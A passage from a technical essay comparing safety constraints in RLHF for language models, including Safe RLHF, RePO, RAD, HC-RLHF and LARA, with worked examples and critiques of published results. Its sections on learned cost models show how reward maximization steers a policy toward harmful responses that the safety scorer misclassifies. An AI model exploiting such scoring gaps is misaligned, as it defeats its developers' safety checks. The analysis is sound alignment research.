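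This argument works only if costs measure amounts of harm and can be added together. Refusing one user does not undo an injury to another, so safe responses should count as zero harm, however safe they are. The case for averaging therefore supports a budget on the indicator cost, the rectified cost or a direct estimate of injuries much more strongly than it supports averaging Safe RLHF's signed cost. In the medical advice example, a budget of 0.01 on the rectified cost would allow the useful answer without giving any credit for refusals.

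Dai and colleagues used an average mainly for practical reasons, but they also warn against "over-optimizing for harmlessness". Their multiplier falls when the mean cost is within the limit, so training can shift back toward helpfulness. They report that by the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

Pandit and colleagues also chose an average deliberately. Their method penalizes the mean cost only when it exceeds the threshold, and they state that this enforces safety in expectation rather than for each sample. They argue that constraining every response would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", where the worst response found so far drives the training. This objection applies to one way of training, and the truncated tilt can be derived without maximizing any violation. But the truncated tilt is brittle in another sense.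 In the medical example, lowering the useful answer's cost from 0.01 to −0.01 would raise its probability from zero to more than 99%, while the expected-cost optimum would barely change. This sensitivity matters more when a learned model supplies the cost.

Kim and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that in safety-critical applications "even small violations may lead to significant risks." The two sides seem to disagree largely because they have different harms in mind. Constraining an average is a reasonable way to limit minor harms that many responses share, but it works poorly for harms that are catastrophic even once, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, because no number of harmless replies makes up for one such response.

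### The guarantees compared

The table shows what each constraint alone implies when the cost is exact. Here −M is the lowest possible cost, w is a prompt's share of the population, and a random prompt is drawn from the population the constraint covers.

| | Mean signed cost at most τ | Mean indicator cost at most τ | Pointwise constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One response to a random prompt | Cost is t or more with probability at most (τ + M)/(t + M) | Unsafe with probability at most τ | Safe |
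| One response to a particular prompt | No useful limit unless the prompt is very common | Unsafe with probability at most τ/w | Safe |
| n responses to random prompts | At least one cost of t or more with probability at most n(τ + M)/(t + M) | At least one unsafe with probability at most nτ | All safe |
| The whole prompt population | Mean cost at most τ | Unsafe share at most τ | No unsafe responses |
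| A population with a different mix | Mean cost can exceed τ | Unsafe share at most kτ if no prompt becomes more than k times as common | No unsafe responses, if the reference policy can give a safe response to every prompt |

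## What happens when a learned model scores the harm

The guarantees so far assume that the cost c(x,y) measures harm exactly. In practice developers use a learned score ĉ(x,y), so both constraints limit the score instead of the harm. A policy's mean harm can exceed the budget even when its mean score doesn't, and a policy that gives only responses with ĉ(x,y) ≤ 0 can still give harmful ones. Small scoring errors usually weaken the expected-cost guarantee only slightly, because they barely change the mean. The pointwise guarantee is easier to break, because a single harmful response scored at or below zero violates it.

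Even a score that matched its training labels perfectly would only reproduce human judgments of harm. The crowdworkers who labeled Dai and colleagues' data agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time.

### Average errors and the expected-cost constraint

Huang and colleagues prove that small average errors in the safety score cause a proportionally small violation of the expected-cost constraint. Let e = ĉ − c be the scoring error, and draw two responses to the same prompt independently from the reference policy. The score has accuracy ε if

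E[ (e(x,y₁) − e(x,y₀))² ] ≤ ε²

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, so it doesn't count. If a policy π̂ achieves their required margin of improvement over the reference policy on the learned score, its true improvement falls short of the margin by at most

(ε/√2)(1 + √M),  where M = E[ (π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))² ]

and M averages over prompts and reference responses.

Because π̂ meets the learned constraint, any shortfall must come from scoring errors on the reference policy's responses or on π̂'s. After subtracting each prompt's mean error, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is at most ε/√2, which bounds the reference policy's contribution to the shortfall. Reweighting the reference responses by π̂/π_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound √M times as large for π̂'s contribution.

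M is 1 when the policy equals the reference policy, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. For the expected-cost optimum in the four-response example, with a budget of zero, M is about 1.12 and the shortfall is at most 1.45ε. For a policy that always gave a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the bound would be about 700ε. So small errors guarantee a small shortfall only if the policy stays close to the responses on which the score is accurate.

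The theorem assumes strict feasibility and a policy that meets the learned constraint exactly, which training only approximates. It also assumes bounded rewards and scores, so that M is finite. The accuracy condition holds only with high probability, because the score is learned from a random sample of comparisons. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true score is bounded. Four times as much data would then halve the bound on ε.

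Safe RLHF compares the mean cost with a fixed budget, so an error shared by every response matters. If every score is 0.5 too low, a policy whose mean learned cost equals the budget has a true mean cost 0.5 above it. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds the error in the mean cost by √M times the root-mean-square error of the scores under the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues also bound the loss in the objective using only the reward model's errors, but that half of the theorem seems to need another assumption. The proof treats the true optimum as if it satisfied the learned constraint. But an error in the safety score can make the learned constraint stricter than the true one, which can lower the objective even if the reward model is perfect.

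### One misjudged response

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the score understates its cost by 5. This error adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error, so the score can still look accurate on average. But if the response's score is below zero, the truncated tilt built from that score will keep the response.

A pointwise guarantee would need a bound on the score's error for every possible response, which no finite test set can establish. Average accuracy supports only a bound on the probability of a harmful response. If m is the probability that the reference policy gives a harmful response that the score passes, then the trained policy gives such a response with probability at most √(Mm). The pointwise constraint on a learned score therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as an average constraint on the indicator cost.

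### A filter with a 14% error rate

Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF, and it classified the safety of held-out responses with 85.83% accuracy. That figure doesn't separate misses (harmful responses that pass) from false alarms (safe responses that the filter removes). This illustration assumes that both rates are 14% and that the errors are spread evenly across a large pool of responses, 65% of them unsafe, as under the reward tilt in the example.

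The filter passes 14% of the unsafe responses (about 9% of the pool) and 86% of the safe ones (about 30% of the pool). About 23% of the responses that pass are therefore unsafe.

Filtering multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by the miss rate divided by the share of safe responses that pass, here 0.14/0.86 ≈ 0.16. Applied to the reference policy, which is unsafe 30% of the time, the same filter would leave only 6.5% unsafe. The reward tilt increases the share of harmful responses that reach the filter, so more of the responses that pass are unsafe. To leave 1% unsafe after the tilt, with the same false-alarm rate, the miss rate would have to be about 0.5%.

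Error rates also depend on the data. The cost model's accuracy in Safe RLHF fell from about 96% in the first round to 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third, perhaps because responses to the newly added attack prompts were harder to judge.

### Error rates of newer classifiers

Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier directly on safe and unsafe labels and tested it on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data. It missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses (1.5%) and flagged 22 of 466 safe ones (4.7%). At those rates, only about 2.8% of the responses that pass the filter in the illustration would be unsafe.

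On the same data, they report that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged every unsafe response but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' 85.83%. Perhaps the two groups used different versions of the model or scaled its scores differently.

Zero misses in 534 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.6%. In the illustration, so few safe responses pass this filter that even that miss rate would leave roughly 10% of the passing responses unsafe. False alarms can therefore make a filtered model less safe as well as less useful.

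Pandit and colleagues' classifier did much worse on fresh responses. They tested a version trained on their own curated examples and had human experts check the responses it passed.

| Source of 1,000 responses | Passed by the classifier | Judged unsafe by experts | Unsafe share of those passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF model | 786 | 72 | 9.2% |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | 898 | 56 | 6.2% |

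The classifier flagged 214 responses from the Safe RLHF model. Even if all 214 were unsafe, it missed at least 72 of the 286 unsafe responses, or 25%. The same calculation for the paper's own model gives at least 35%. Both rates are far above the 1.5% miss rate on the standard test data, although the two measurements differ in both training data and responses. I would put more weight on the fresh responses, since a deployed filter has to judge what a model currently writes.

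### Reward maximization favors the misses

The truncated tilt favors higher-reward responses among all those that pass, including harmful ones mistakenly scored as safe. The illustration instead assumes that reward is unrelated to which errors remain.

Suppose that, in the four-response example, the learned model flags the mildly harmful answer but assigns the severely harmful one a cost of −1 instead of +4. The truncated tilt then removes the mildly harmful answer and redistributes its probability among the remaining answers, so the severely harmful one appears 39% of the time, compared with 23% under the reward tilt.

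The expected-cost constraint fails differently with the same score. The severely harmful answer counts as a safe response that offsets harm, so the reward tilt has a mean score of −0.21 and meets a budget of zero. The multiplier drops to zero and the policy is unsafe 65% of the time. The pointwise policy is safer overall but gives the severely harmful answer more often than this policy does.

Lowering β makes misses more dangerous. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million. A missed harmful response with a reference probability of one in a million would then be nearly 1,000 times as likely as a safe answer with a reference probability of one half. A test on responses from the reference policy would almost certainly not have included the harmful response.

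Better scores seem to produce safer models. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's Lagrangian training and replaced only the cost model with their own. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, which still left more than a quarter unsafe.

False alarms instead remove safe responses, and how far the objective falls depends on which ones. If they remove a random 14% of the safe responses to a prompt, the policy can still use the rest, and the objective falls by only about 0.15β relative to a perfect filter. If the score flags the one safe answer in the example, only the refusal is left, and the objective drops from 0.44 to −1.61. A score that consistently flags safe responses on one topic could therefore make a model useless on that topic, even if the score's overall error rate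 is low.

### A stricter threshold

A developer can require ĉ ≤ −m instead of ĉ ≤ 0. If the score never understates a cost by more than m, every response that passes is safe. Such an m is hard to find, because the score's average accuracy doesn't bound its largest error.

A margin can still reduce misses. To illustrate the downside, suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe responses each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a threshold of zero misclassifies 14% of each group. Suppose also that reward is unrelated to the score within each group. The table uses the same pool, in which 65% of responses are unsafe, with β = 1.

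| Threshold | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses removed | Unsafe share of those passed | Loss in the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 23% | 0.93 |
| −1 | 1.9% | 47% | 6% | 1.61 |
| −2 | 0.1% | 82% | 1% | 2.75 |

A perfect filter would lower the objective by 1.04. The filter with a threshold of zero lowers it by less only because it keeps some harmful responses with high rewards. Reducing the unsafe share to 1% by changing the threshold alone removes more than four fifths of the safe responses, so a more accurate score would be a much better remedy if developers can get one.

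No threshold helps when the learned model assigns a wrong score with high confidence. If the severely harmful answer has the same score as the safe answer, −1, any threshold that removes the harmful answer also removes the safe one.

A margin suits the expected-cost constraint better, because only the mean error matters there. Dai and colleagues required a mean cost of at most −3 in later rounds, so the true mean would still be at most zero if the score understated it by up to 3, although correcting for scoring errors was not their stated purpose.

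### Do cost models react to keywords?

Pandit and colleagues claim that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith, yet the cost model gives it an unsafe score of 0.80. In another, the response refuses to help steal government data and calls the request "dangerous and unethical", and it scores 0.70.

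They also tested the cost models on responses to XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. On responses from the Safe RLHF model, they counted the Safe RLHF cost model as correct for 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones. Their own classifier scored 225 and 187, close to the human evaluators' 221 and 179.

These results show that the cost model, as used in these tests, was badly wrong, but they don't show that keywords were the cause. The model also rejected 906 of the Safe RLHF model's 1,000 responses to prompts chosen at random from the test set. A misplaced threshold would produce the same pattern. A cleaner test would change one word in an otherwise identical response and compare the scores.

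The labels also somewhat favor the classifier. Pandit and colleagues wrote and labeled much of its training data, and they count any content that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This includes a list of ways for characters in a dystopian novel to evade surveillance. They acknowledge that their 2,500 training examples cover a limited range of harms.

They also attribute the false alarms to comparisons outweighing the safety labels. A prompt with K responses has K(K−1)/2 pairs but only K labels, and they calculate that five responses are enough to push a safe response's cost to about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. But Safe RLHF's loss includes safety terms for both responses in every pair, so the weight of the labels grows with the number of comparisons. Redoing their calculation with one safety term per comparison gives a cost of −0.45, which correctly counts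 as safe.

Dai and colleagues had also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. The two groups used different classifiers and data, so neither result settles whether comparisons help or hurt.

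## Constraints of intermediate strictness

Several constraints are stricter than a limit on average cost but still allow some unsafe responses. A limit on each prompt's average cost stops harmless prompts from offsetting dangerous ones. Averaging only the positive part of the cost is stricter still, because safe responses then can't offset unsafe ones. Other constraints cap the share of unsafe responses or the mean cost of the worst ones, or compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. With β = 1 and the limits used below, the optimal policy in the four-response example gives an unsafe response between 5% and 43% of the time, depending on the constraint.

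### A separate average for each prompt

The mildest change is to take the average one prompt at a time:

E[c(x,y) | x] ≤ τ  for every prompt x

The optimum is still an exponential tilt, but each prompt has its own multiplier λ(x):

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λ(x)c(x,y))/β )

For each prompt x, λ(x) minimizes the dual function β log Z_λ(x) + λτ. A finite minimizer exists if the reference policy assigns positive probability to a response with cost below τ.

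With a budget of zero, the four-response prompt has λ = 0.302 and gets an unsafe response 43% of the time, the same as when it was the only prompt. The two constraints differ once harmless prompts are added. With enough of them, the overall constraint stops binding and the four-response prompt gets an unsafe response 65% of the time, while the per-prompt constraint keeps the rate at 43%.

The per-prompt constraint does nothing about compensation within a prompt, however.

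### Averaging only the harm

Averaging the rectified cost max(c, 0) stops compensation within a prompt as well:

E[ max(c(x,y), 0) ] ≤ τ

The optimal policy tilts the reference policy by r − λ max(c, 0). In the example, the mean rectified cost is 1.33 under the reward tilt and 0.45 under the reference policy. A budget of 0.1 requires λ ≈ 2.37, and the policy then gives the mildly harmful answer 10% of the time and the severely harmful one about 0.004% of the time. Lowering the refusal's cost from −2 to −10 would not change this policy, although the same change made the policy more dangerous under the signed average.

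With a positive budget, most of the permitted unsafe responses can still occur on a few prompts, unless the developer sets a separate budget for each prompt. A budget of zero allows no unsafe responses, so it is equivalent to the pointwise constraint.

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) is built on this last fact. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Peng and colleagues describe its constraints as "imposed on every prompt", which sounds like a per-prompt average. Their formula is stricter. It requires c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response that the policy gives, and they prove that this is equivalent to

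min over π, max over λ ≥ 0:  −E[r(x,y)] + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ E[ max(c(x,y), 0) ]

If a policy has any chance of an unsafe response, the inner maximum is infinite, so that policy can't be the minimizer. If it has no such chance, the penalty is zero. The equivalence therefore depends on λ having no upper limit.

At each training step, λ rises by a small multiple of the batch's mean rectified cost, so it never falls, unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues also cap λ to keep it manageable. With λ capped, the optimum of the penalized problem still gives every unsafe response some probability. Their practical algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It updates the policy on safe responses to increase reward alone, and on unsafe responses using a combination of reward and cost that gives cost more weight as λ grows.

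The main experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and took its prompts and its cost and reward models from Safe RLHF. A second experiment repeated it on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Responses with cost at most zero | Change in mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
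| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

RePO is safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models. It is less clear how much of this comes from the rectifier, because RePO also lowered the mean cost. The 3-billion-parameter RePO model and the 7-billion-parameter Safe RLHF model have almost the same mean cost and similar shares of unsafe responses (8.5% and 9.4%). This comparison is only suggestive because they are different models, but RePO may be safer simply because it lowered the mean cost more. The cost model that scored these responses was also used in training. GPT-4, judging responses to a partly different set of prompts, rated only 72% of the 7-billion-parameter RePO model's responses safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

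### A cap on the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits how often a response is unsafe:

P( c(x,y) > 0 ) ≤ ε

This constraint is the expected-cost constraint applied to the indicator cost, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by exp(−λ/β). In the example, ε = 10% gives λ ≈ 2.80.

The resulting policy gives the severely harmful answer 3.5% of the time. The policy trained with a rectified budget of 0.1 almost never gives it, although about 10% of that policy's responses are also unsafe. A chance constraint therefore suits a developer who trusts the cost model's classification of responses as safe or unsafe, but not its estimates of how harmful they are.

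Like the other constraints on averages, a cap on the overall probability of an unsafe response can allow every response to a rare prompt to be unsafe. A separate 1% cap for each prompt prevents this. On a prompt where the reward tilt produces unsafe responses 99.9% of the time, the per-prompt cap lowers the objective by about 6.8, nearly as much as the 6.9 under the pointwise constraint.

### The mean of the worst cases

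Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean cost of the worst responses. At level α, it covers the worst 1 − α of them:

CVaR_α(c) = min over t of { t + E[ max(c − t, 0) ] / (1 − α) }

At α = 0, CVaR is the mean cost, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the highest cost the policy can produce. Raising α from 0 toward 1 therefore tightens the constraint CVaR ≤ 0 from the expected-cost constraint toward the pointwise one.

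The expected-cost optimum in the example has a mean cost of zero, but the worst tenth of its responses has a mean cost of about 3.3. If CVaR at α = 0.9 must be at most zero, fewer than a tenth of responses can be unsafe, because otherwise the whole worst tenth would have positive costs. The optimum under this constraint gives the mildly harmful answer 4.9% of the time and the severely harmful one 0.02% of the time.

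Safe answers still offset unsafe ones inside the tail, because about half of the worst tenth consists of safe answers with a cost of −1. If both safe responses had a cost of −10, the constraint would permit the mildly harmful answer up to 9% of the time instead of 5%. Using the rectified cost inside CVaR removes this effect, but the constraint then differs from the pointwise one only if the budget is positive.

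CVaR is also harder to optimize than an average. For a fixed t, the constraint is a limit on the mean of max(c − t, 0), and the optimum is an exponential tilt. But the right t depends on the policy, and a mixture of two policies that each meet the limit can exceed it. The allowed policies therefore don't form a convex set, so the earlier proof of strong duality doesn't apply. In the example, trying t = −2 and t = −1 is enough, and t = −1 gives the better policy.

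### Comparing whole distributions

First-order stochastic dominance compares the policy with the reference policy at every cost threshold:

P_π(c > t) ≤ P_ref(c > t)  for every t

A first-order stochastic dominance constraint applies a chance constraint at every cost threshold, where the limit is the reference policy's probability of exceeding that threshold. Equivalently, Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q, where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses does not exceed. Any average of quantiles with nonnegative weights, including the mean and CVaR at every level, is then no higher than under the reference policy.

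In the example, dominance means at most 30% unsafe responses, at most 5% severely harmful ones and at least 20% refusals. The best policy that meets all three limits is the reference policy, because reward rises with cost in this example. Any policy with lower costs therefore has a lower mean reward, and it also incurs a KL penalty for departing from the reference. Alignment under strict dominance would leave the policy unchanged on this prompt. It has more room to improve the policy when some safer responses are also more helpful, or when the developer compares costs pooled over many prompts.

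| Constraint in the example | Refusal | Safe answer | Mildly harmful | Severely harmful | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost at most 0 | 9.4% | 47.5% | 35.3% | 7.8% | 1.35 |
| Dominance over the reference policy | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 1.15 |
| Unsafe at most 10% of the time | 11.5% | 78.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 0.83 |
| Mean rectified cost at most 0.1 | 11.5% | 78.5% | 10.0% | 0.004% | 0.79 |
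| Mean of the worst tenth at most 0 | 12.2% | 82.8% | 4.9% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| Pointwise | 12.8% | 87.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

The order of the rows depends on the limits. For example, a chance constraint at 0.1% would be much stricter than CVaR at this level. Unlike the other constraints, dominance sets no absolute standard of safety, so it is easy to satisfy when the reference policy is dangerous.

### What the dominance method trains

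Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a training method based on dominance, which they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Strict dominance is awkward to train toward, so they replace it with

∫ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

This constraint adds up the cost reductions at the quantiles where the trained policy has lower costs, and requires the total to be at least κ. It ignores the quantiles where costs are higher, so it does not guarantee dominance.

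In the example, a policy that refuses 70% of the time and gives the severely harmful answer 30% of the time improves on the reference policy by 0.5 in this sum, because it replaces safe answers with refusals. It would meet the constraint with κ = 0.5, even though it gives the severely harmful answer six times as often as the reference policy and has a higher mean cost (−0.20 instead of −0.45).

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this in their theorem, which guarantees the full reduction of κ in risk only if no quantile gets worse. Any increases make the guaranteed reduction smaller. They say these increases typically approach zero as training converges. Limiting the increases directly would enforce dominance without relying on this tendency.

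A weighting function lets the developer emphasize some quantiles. Equal weights target the mean, weighting only the top quantiles targets CVaR, and putting all the weight on one quantile targets value at risk (VaR), which corresponds to a chance constraint. During training, the method estimates quantiles from sampled responses and gives each response a bonus for every quantile at or above its cost. The size of each bonus comes from a smoothed optimal-transport calculation, which matches the two cost distributions at the lowest total penalty.

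The RAD experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with κ = 10. For comparison, Safe RLHF was given a budget of −10, because the reference policy's mean cost was about zero. Over three random seeds, the cost model rated 55% of the reference policy's responses safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights and 92% with equal weights. It did worst with VaR weights, at 88% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A constraint on a single quantile gives no direct signal about responses beyond it, which may explain the instability.

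The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which its objective targets. It also scored lower on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged its responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A milder weighting toward high quantiles did better, with responses judged less harmful on 30.4% of prompts and more harmful on 20.7%. Emphasizing the tail may therefore help on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence comes from one small model.

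### Confidence about the policy

"High-confidence" safety methods use a probability differently. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present HC-RLHF, whose guarantee is

Pr( E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ under the returned policy ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the data used to train and test the policy. With δ = 0.1, at most one run in ten returns a policy whose mean cost exceeds the budget. A chance constraint with ε = 0.1 instead allows at most one response in ten to be unsafe.

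HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains with a pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its mean. Finally, it samples responses to the m reserved prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on their mean cost:

sample mean + t_(1−δ, m−1) × sample standard deviation / √m

where t_(1−δ, m−1) comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within budget, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the original model. The guarantee requires independent samples, an approximately normal sample mean and the same distribution of prompts after release.

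A policy can pass this test and still often produce unsafe responses. In the four-response example, raising λ from 0.302 to 0.331 lowers the mean cost to about −0.07. With 4,000 test responses, a budget of zero and δ = 0.1, the resulting policy would pass about 94% of the time, although 41% of its responses are unsafe. Applying the same test to the indicator cost would be much more informative, because it would certify a limit on the share of unsafe responses.

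To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 resampled training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every run returned a policy, and none of the policies exceeded the budget on a large held-out set. Thirty successes could still occur with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, so the result only just supports the claimed level. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, using one run at each of five budgets. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

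The cost model was trained only on pairwise comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of its cost scale. A mean cost below zero therefore does not show that typical responses are safe.

### Where the rectifier sits

Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Pandit and colleagues say that their formulation comes from exact penalty theory, in which a large enough finite penalty gives the same solution as the constraint itself. Whether that can hold depends on where the formula takes the positive part:

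Average first:  E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ max( E[c] − τ, 0 )

Each response first:  E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ E[ max(c − τ, 0) ]

The training objective averages the cost before applying the max, so it is a penalty version of the ordinary expected-cost constraint, and the exactness claim is correct for that constraint. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier. If λ ≥ λ*, then λ max(E[c] − τ, 0) ≥ λ*(E[c] − τ), so the penalized objective of any policy is at most its Lagrangian at λ*. The Lagrangian is at most the best value achievable within the budget, and only the constrained optimum attains that value.

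Taking the positive part of each response's cost before averaging leaves some violations at every finite λ, because of the KL term. The table compares the two forms in the example, with τ = 0.

| Penalty weight λ | Unsafe share, average first | Unsafe share, each response first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.302 | 43% | 52% |
| 5 | 43% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 43% | about 10⁻¹³ |

With the exact penalty, raising λ above 0.302 has no further effect. The policy then fully satisfies the penalty's constraint, but 43% of its responses are still unsafe. With the inexact penalty, the policy never fully satisfies the constraint, but it becomes much safer as λ increases.

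Pandit and colleagues prove only that the mean cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. This is weaker than exactness, because the required λ grows without limit as ε shrinks. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a nonnegative mean reward, and it omits the KL term. They say a Lagrangian method can't give such a guarantee, but with the KL term, a Lagrangian with λ fixed at λ* has the same optimum as the constrained problem. The practical advantage of their penalty is that any sufficiently large λ works, whereas a fixed Lagrangian multiplier has to equal λ*.

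The cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so no cost is negative, but averaging still lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy could give responses scored 0.01 and 0.99 equally often and incur no penalty. The method takes the positive part of each response's cost only when choosing among sampled responses after training.

One experiment doesn't fit the theory for an exact penalty. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every response fell in the safe region, and many became less helpful. An exact optimum would use the whole budget if the constraint binds, and would not change as λ rose further. The results may differ from this because training has to estimate the average from small batches. With a batch of one, penalizing the average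 is the same as penalizing the individual response, so a large λ on small batches may act partly like a penalty on individual responses.

The main evidence for the method comes from an experiment that changed the cost model and the training objective separately. Human evaluators judged one response per prompt for a random sample of prompts from the group's own test set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
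| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the safe share by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. But for a given cost model and threshold, the Lagrangian method and a sufficiently large fixed penalty have the same optimal policy. If the thresholds matched, the gain must come from whether and how training reached that optimum, not from a stricter constraint.

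## Enforcing each constraint while sampling

A developer can apply either constraint without retraining the model by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them and choosing which one to return. The pointwise constraint suits this approach because a filter can block a flagged response however the sampler produced it. The expected-cost constraint is harder to enforce because the mean cost depends on how often the system returns each response. An inaccurate sampler can therefore exceed the budget even with the right multiplier λ.

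### Calibrating λ from samples

Chittepu and colleagues call their method for the expected-cost constraint Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). It estimates the dual function, whose minimum gives the optimal λ, from responses that the reference policy writes to a set of calibration prompts. The developer samples K responses to each prompt, scores each one with the reward and cost models, and computes

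ĝ(λ) = average over prompts of β log( (1/K) Σ_k exp( (r_k − λc_k)/β ) ) + λτ

The slope of ĝ is the budget minus an estimated mean cost. In that estimate, each sampled response to a prompt has a weight proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). The estimated cost never rises as λ increases, so binary search finds the λ at which that cost equals the budget.

In the four-response example with β = 1 and a budget of zero, a search for λ between 0 and 1 starts at 0.5. With enough samples, the estimated mean cost there is −0.41, so λ must be smaller. At 0.25 the estimate is 0.13, so λ must be larger. Ten such steps locate the answer, 0.302, to within 0.001. Each step reuses the same scores, so the search takes almost no computation.

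Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. Their cautious estimate of λ was the 97.5th percentile across 10,000 resamples, which took about two minutes to compute.

They also prove that the estimate approaches the true λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants in the theorem are too large to be useful. In the four-response example, with the search limited to λ ≤ 1, the theorem guarantees nothing unless there are more than 10²⁵ responses per prompt. In practice the method needs far fewer. A Taylor approximation suggests that 20 responses per prompt, with many prompts, would give a λ of about 0.29 instead of 0.302.

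### LARA's results on two small models

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's instruction data. For each test prompt, the system used best-of-N sampling to generate 20 candidates and selected the one with the highest r − λc. The budget was −4 for Llama, which gave λ = 0.6, and 0.8 for Qwen, which gave λ = 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues chose different budgets because the Llama model already had a low mean cost. They trained the cost models on comparisons alone, so a cost of zero does not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

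They also varied the budget for Llama.

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Measured mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

The mean cost stayed within every budget in the table and was usually about 0.13 below the budget when the constraint was binding. The deliberately high estimate of λ may explain part of that gap.

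The search found no λ that meets a budget of −5, but this may be due more to the number of candidates than to the model. With a very large λ, the system returns the lowest-cost response out of 20 candidates, which has a mean cost of about −4.5. Choosing from 200 candidates would lower that mean, so a budget of −5 might then be feasible.

Chittepu and colleagues compared the Llama system with other methods on 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails test set, scoring the responses with Safe RLHF's public 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, choosing from 20 candidates with λ = 0.6 gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better than either. Responses were highly harmful with λ = 0, while those with λ = 2 were less helpful than with λ = 0.6 and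 only slightly more harmless.

GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first but rated the 20-candidate system about level with SafeDPO, and its ratings of that system barely changed with λ. Its tendency to rate helpfulness and harmlessness alike can't fully explain the flat ratings, because it rated several token-by-token methods as more harmless when λ rose. Choosing among 20 ordinary responses may change the output too little to affect the ratings, since raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the mean cost in the table above by only about 0.6.

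### Best-of-N does not sample the tilted policy

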